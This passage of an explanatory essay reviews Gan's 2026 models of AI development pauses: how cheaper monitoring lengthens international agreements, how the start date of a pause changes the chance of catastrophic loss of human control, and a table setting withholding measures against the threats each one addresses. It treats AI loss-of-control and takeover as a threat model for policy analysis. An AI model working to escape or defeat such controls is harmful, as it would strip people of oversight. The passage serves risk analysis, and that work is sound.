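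A pause by both countries removes that problem but creates another: chips keep accumulating, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. In Gan's example, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each government values. The general finding that cheaper monitoring lets a pause last longer is more convincing, and Amodei's third step depends on it.

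### Why the timing of a pause matters

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the simpler case of a single company with no rival. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Getting from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind one set of pacing proposals.

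Running a model is risky for as long as the company runs it, and training a stronger one adds further risk. A pause in training prevents the added risk, but the risk from running the current model continues. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that makes the current model and all later ones less dangerous.

Whether another month of pause is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Write *m* for how much safety knowledge a month of research adds, *A* for the total hazard still ahead, and *w* for the monthly hazard of running the current model. A month of pause then removes about

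*mA* − *w*

from the total hazard. At the beginning this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. Near the end, the current model is already very dangerous and there is little left for new knowledge to protect against. With the company's usual amount of safety research, the value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9.

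Gan's formulas give the following results for a 12-month pause, after which the company continues as it would have done.

| When the pause starts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the beginning | 40% |
| Month 12 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 90% |

The 40% is an assumption built into the model, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that figure, again following a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The useful result is how sharply the effect of a pause changes with its starting date. A year-long pause starting at month 17 is worse than no pause, because the company spends that year running a system it can barely control.

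A pause does much more good if the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. In that case, pausing at the beginning cuts the risk to 15%, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

The same reasoning applies to withholding a finished AI system, although Gan doesn't discuss it. In the model, the danger of running an AI doesn't depend on how much of the company's computing serves customers. At full speed, customers get 45% of the computing, capability research gets 50% and safety research gets 5%. If the company stopped serving customers, giving their share to capability research would make that research about 38% faster, while giving it to safety research would make safety knowledge accumulate about twice as fast. Real companies would still serve customers with older systems, so the effects would be smaller, but how a company uses the computing it saves could matter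 more than the decision to withhold.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose. One plan starts with 7.5 months of safety research alone, then develops AI at the usual pace while spending more on safety than before. It leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five, because the services are worth much more later. This plan depends on safety research being as productive as in Gan's central case. A more cautious plan works even if research is only 69% as productive, but customers get no service for 30 months.

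The 75% starting risk is higher than most estimates, but a lower one wouldn't change the month in which a pause becomes harmful, because it would reduce the danger of waiting and the danger ahead by the same proportion. The result depends much more on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If safety research yields no knowledge, permanently limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

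Amodei and Bostrom both think that researchers learn more from stronger models, which favours waiting before a pause. Gan tests this by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what people learn at the beginning is useless by then. The best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2. But pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once, so a company that pauses too early adds little risk.

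Bostrom worries that chips will pile up during a pause and that AI will then leap ahead. In Gan's scenario, this leap lowers the risk because the company spends less time with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the beginning lowers the risk by nearly five points, even if nobody learns anything from it. But this assumes that rushing to train a stronger model is no more dangerous than training it slowly. If haste makes mistakes more likely, Bostrom could be right.

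The biggest practical difficulty is that no company knows which month of Gan's scenario it is in. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a company that waits until the danger is obvious may pause at about the time pausing stops helping.

### Matching the measure to the threat

The three kinds of withholding guard against different things, and each has its own cost.

| Decision | Threat it reduces | Threat it leaves or worsens | Benefit it forgoes |
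|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a model to vetted users | Misuse by people who can't pass the checks or find a similar model elsewhere | Misuse by well-qualified attackers; loss of control inside the company | Help for honest people without credentials, especially in biology and security |
| Keeping a model inside the company | Misuse by outsiders; harm by customers' agents; copying by rivals | Loss of control during testing and AI research; power in few hands; an unprepared public | Whatever outsiders would have done with it, apart from results and products the company shares |
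| Slowing development | Loss of control, if safety research uses the time well; misuse of stronger models that don't exist yet | Misuse of existing models; danger from rivals that don't slow down | Earlier treatments and other gains, for everyone including the developer |
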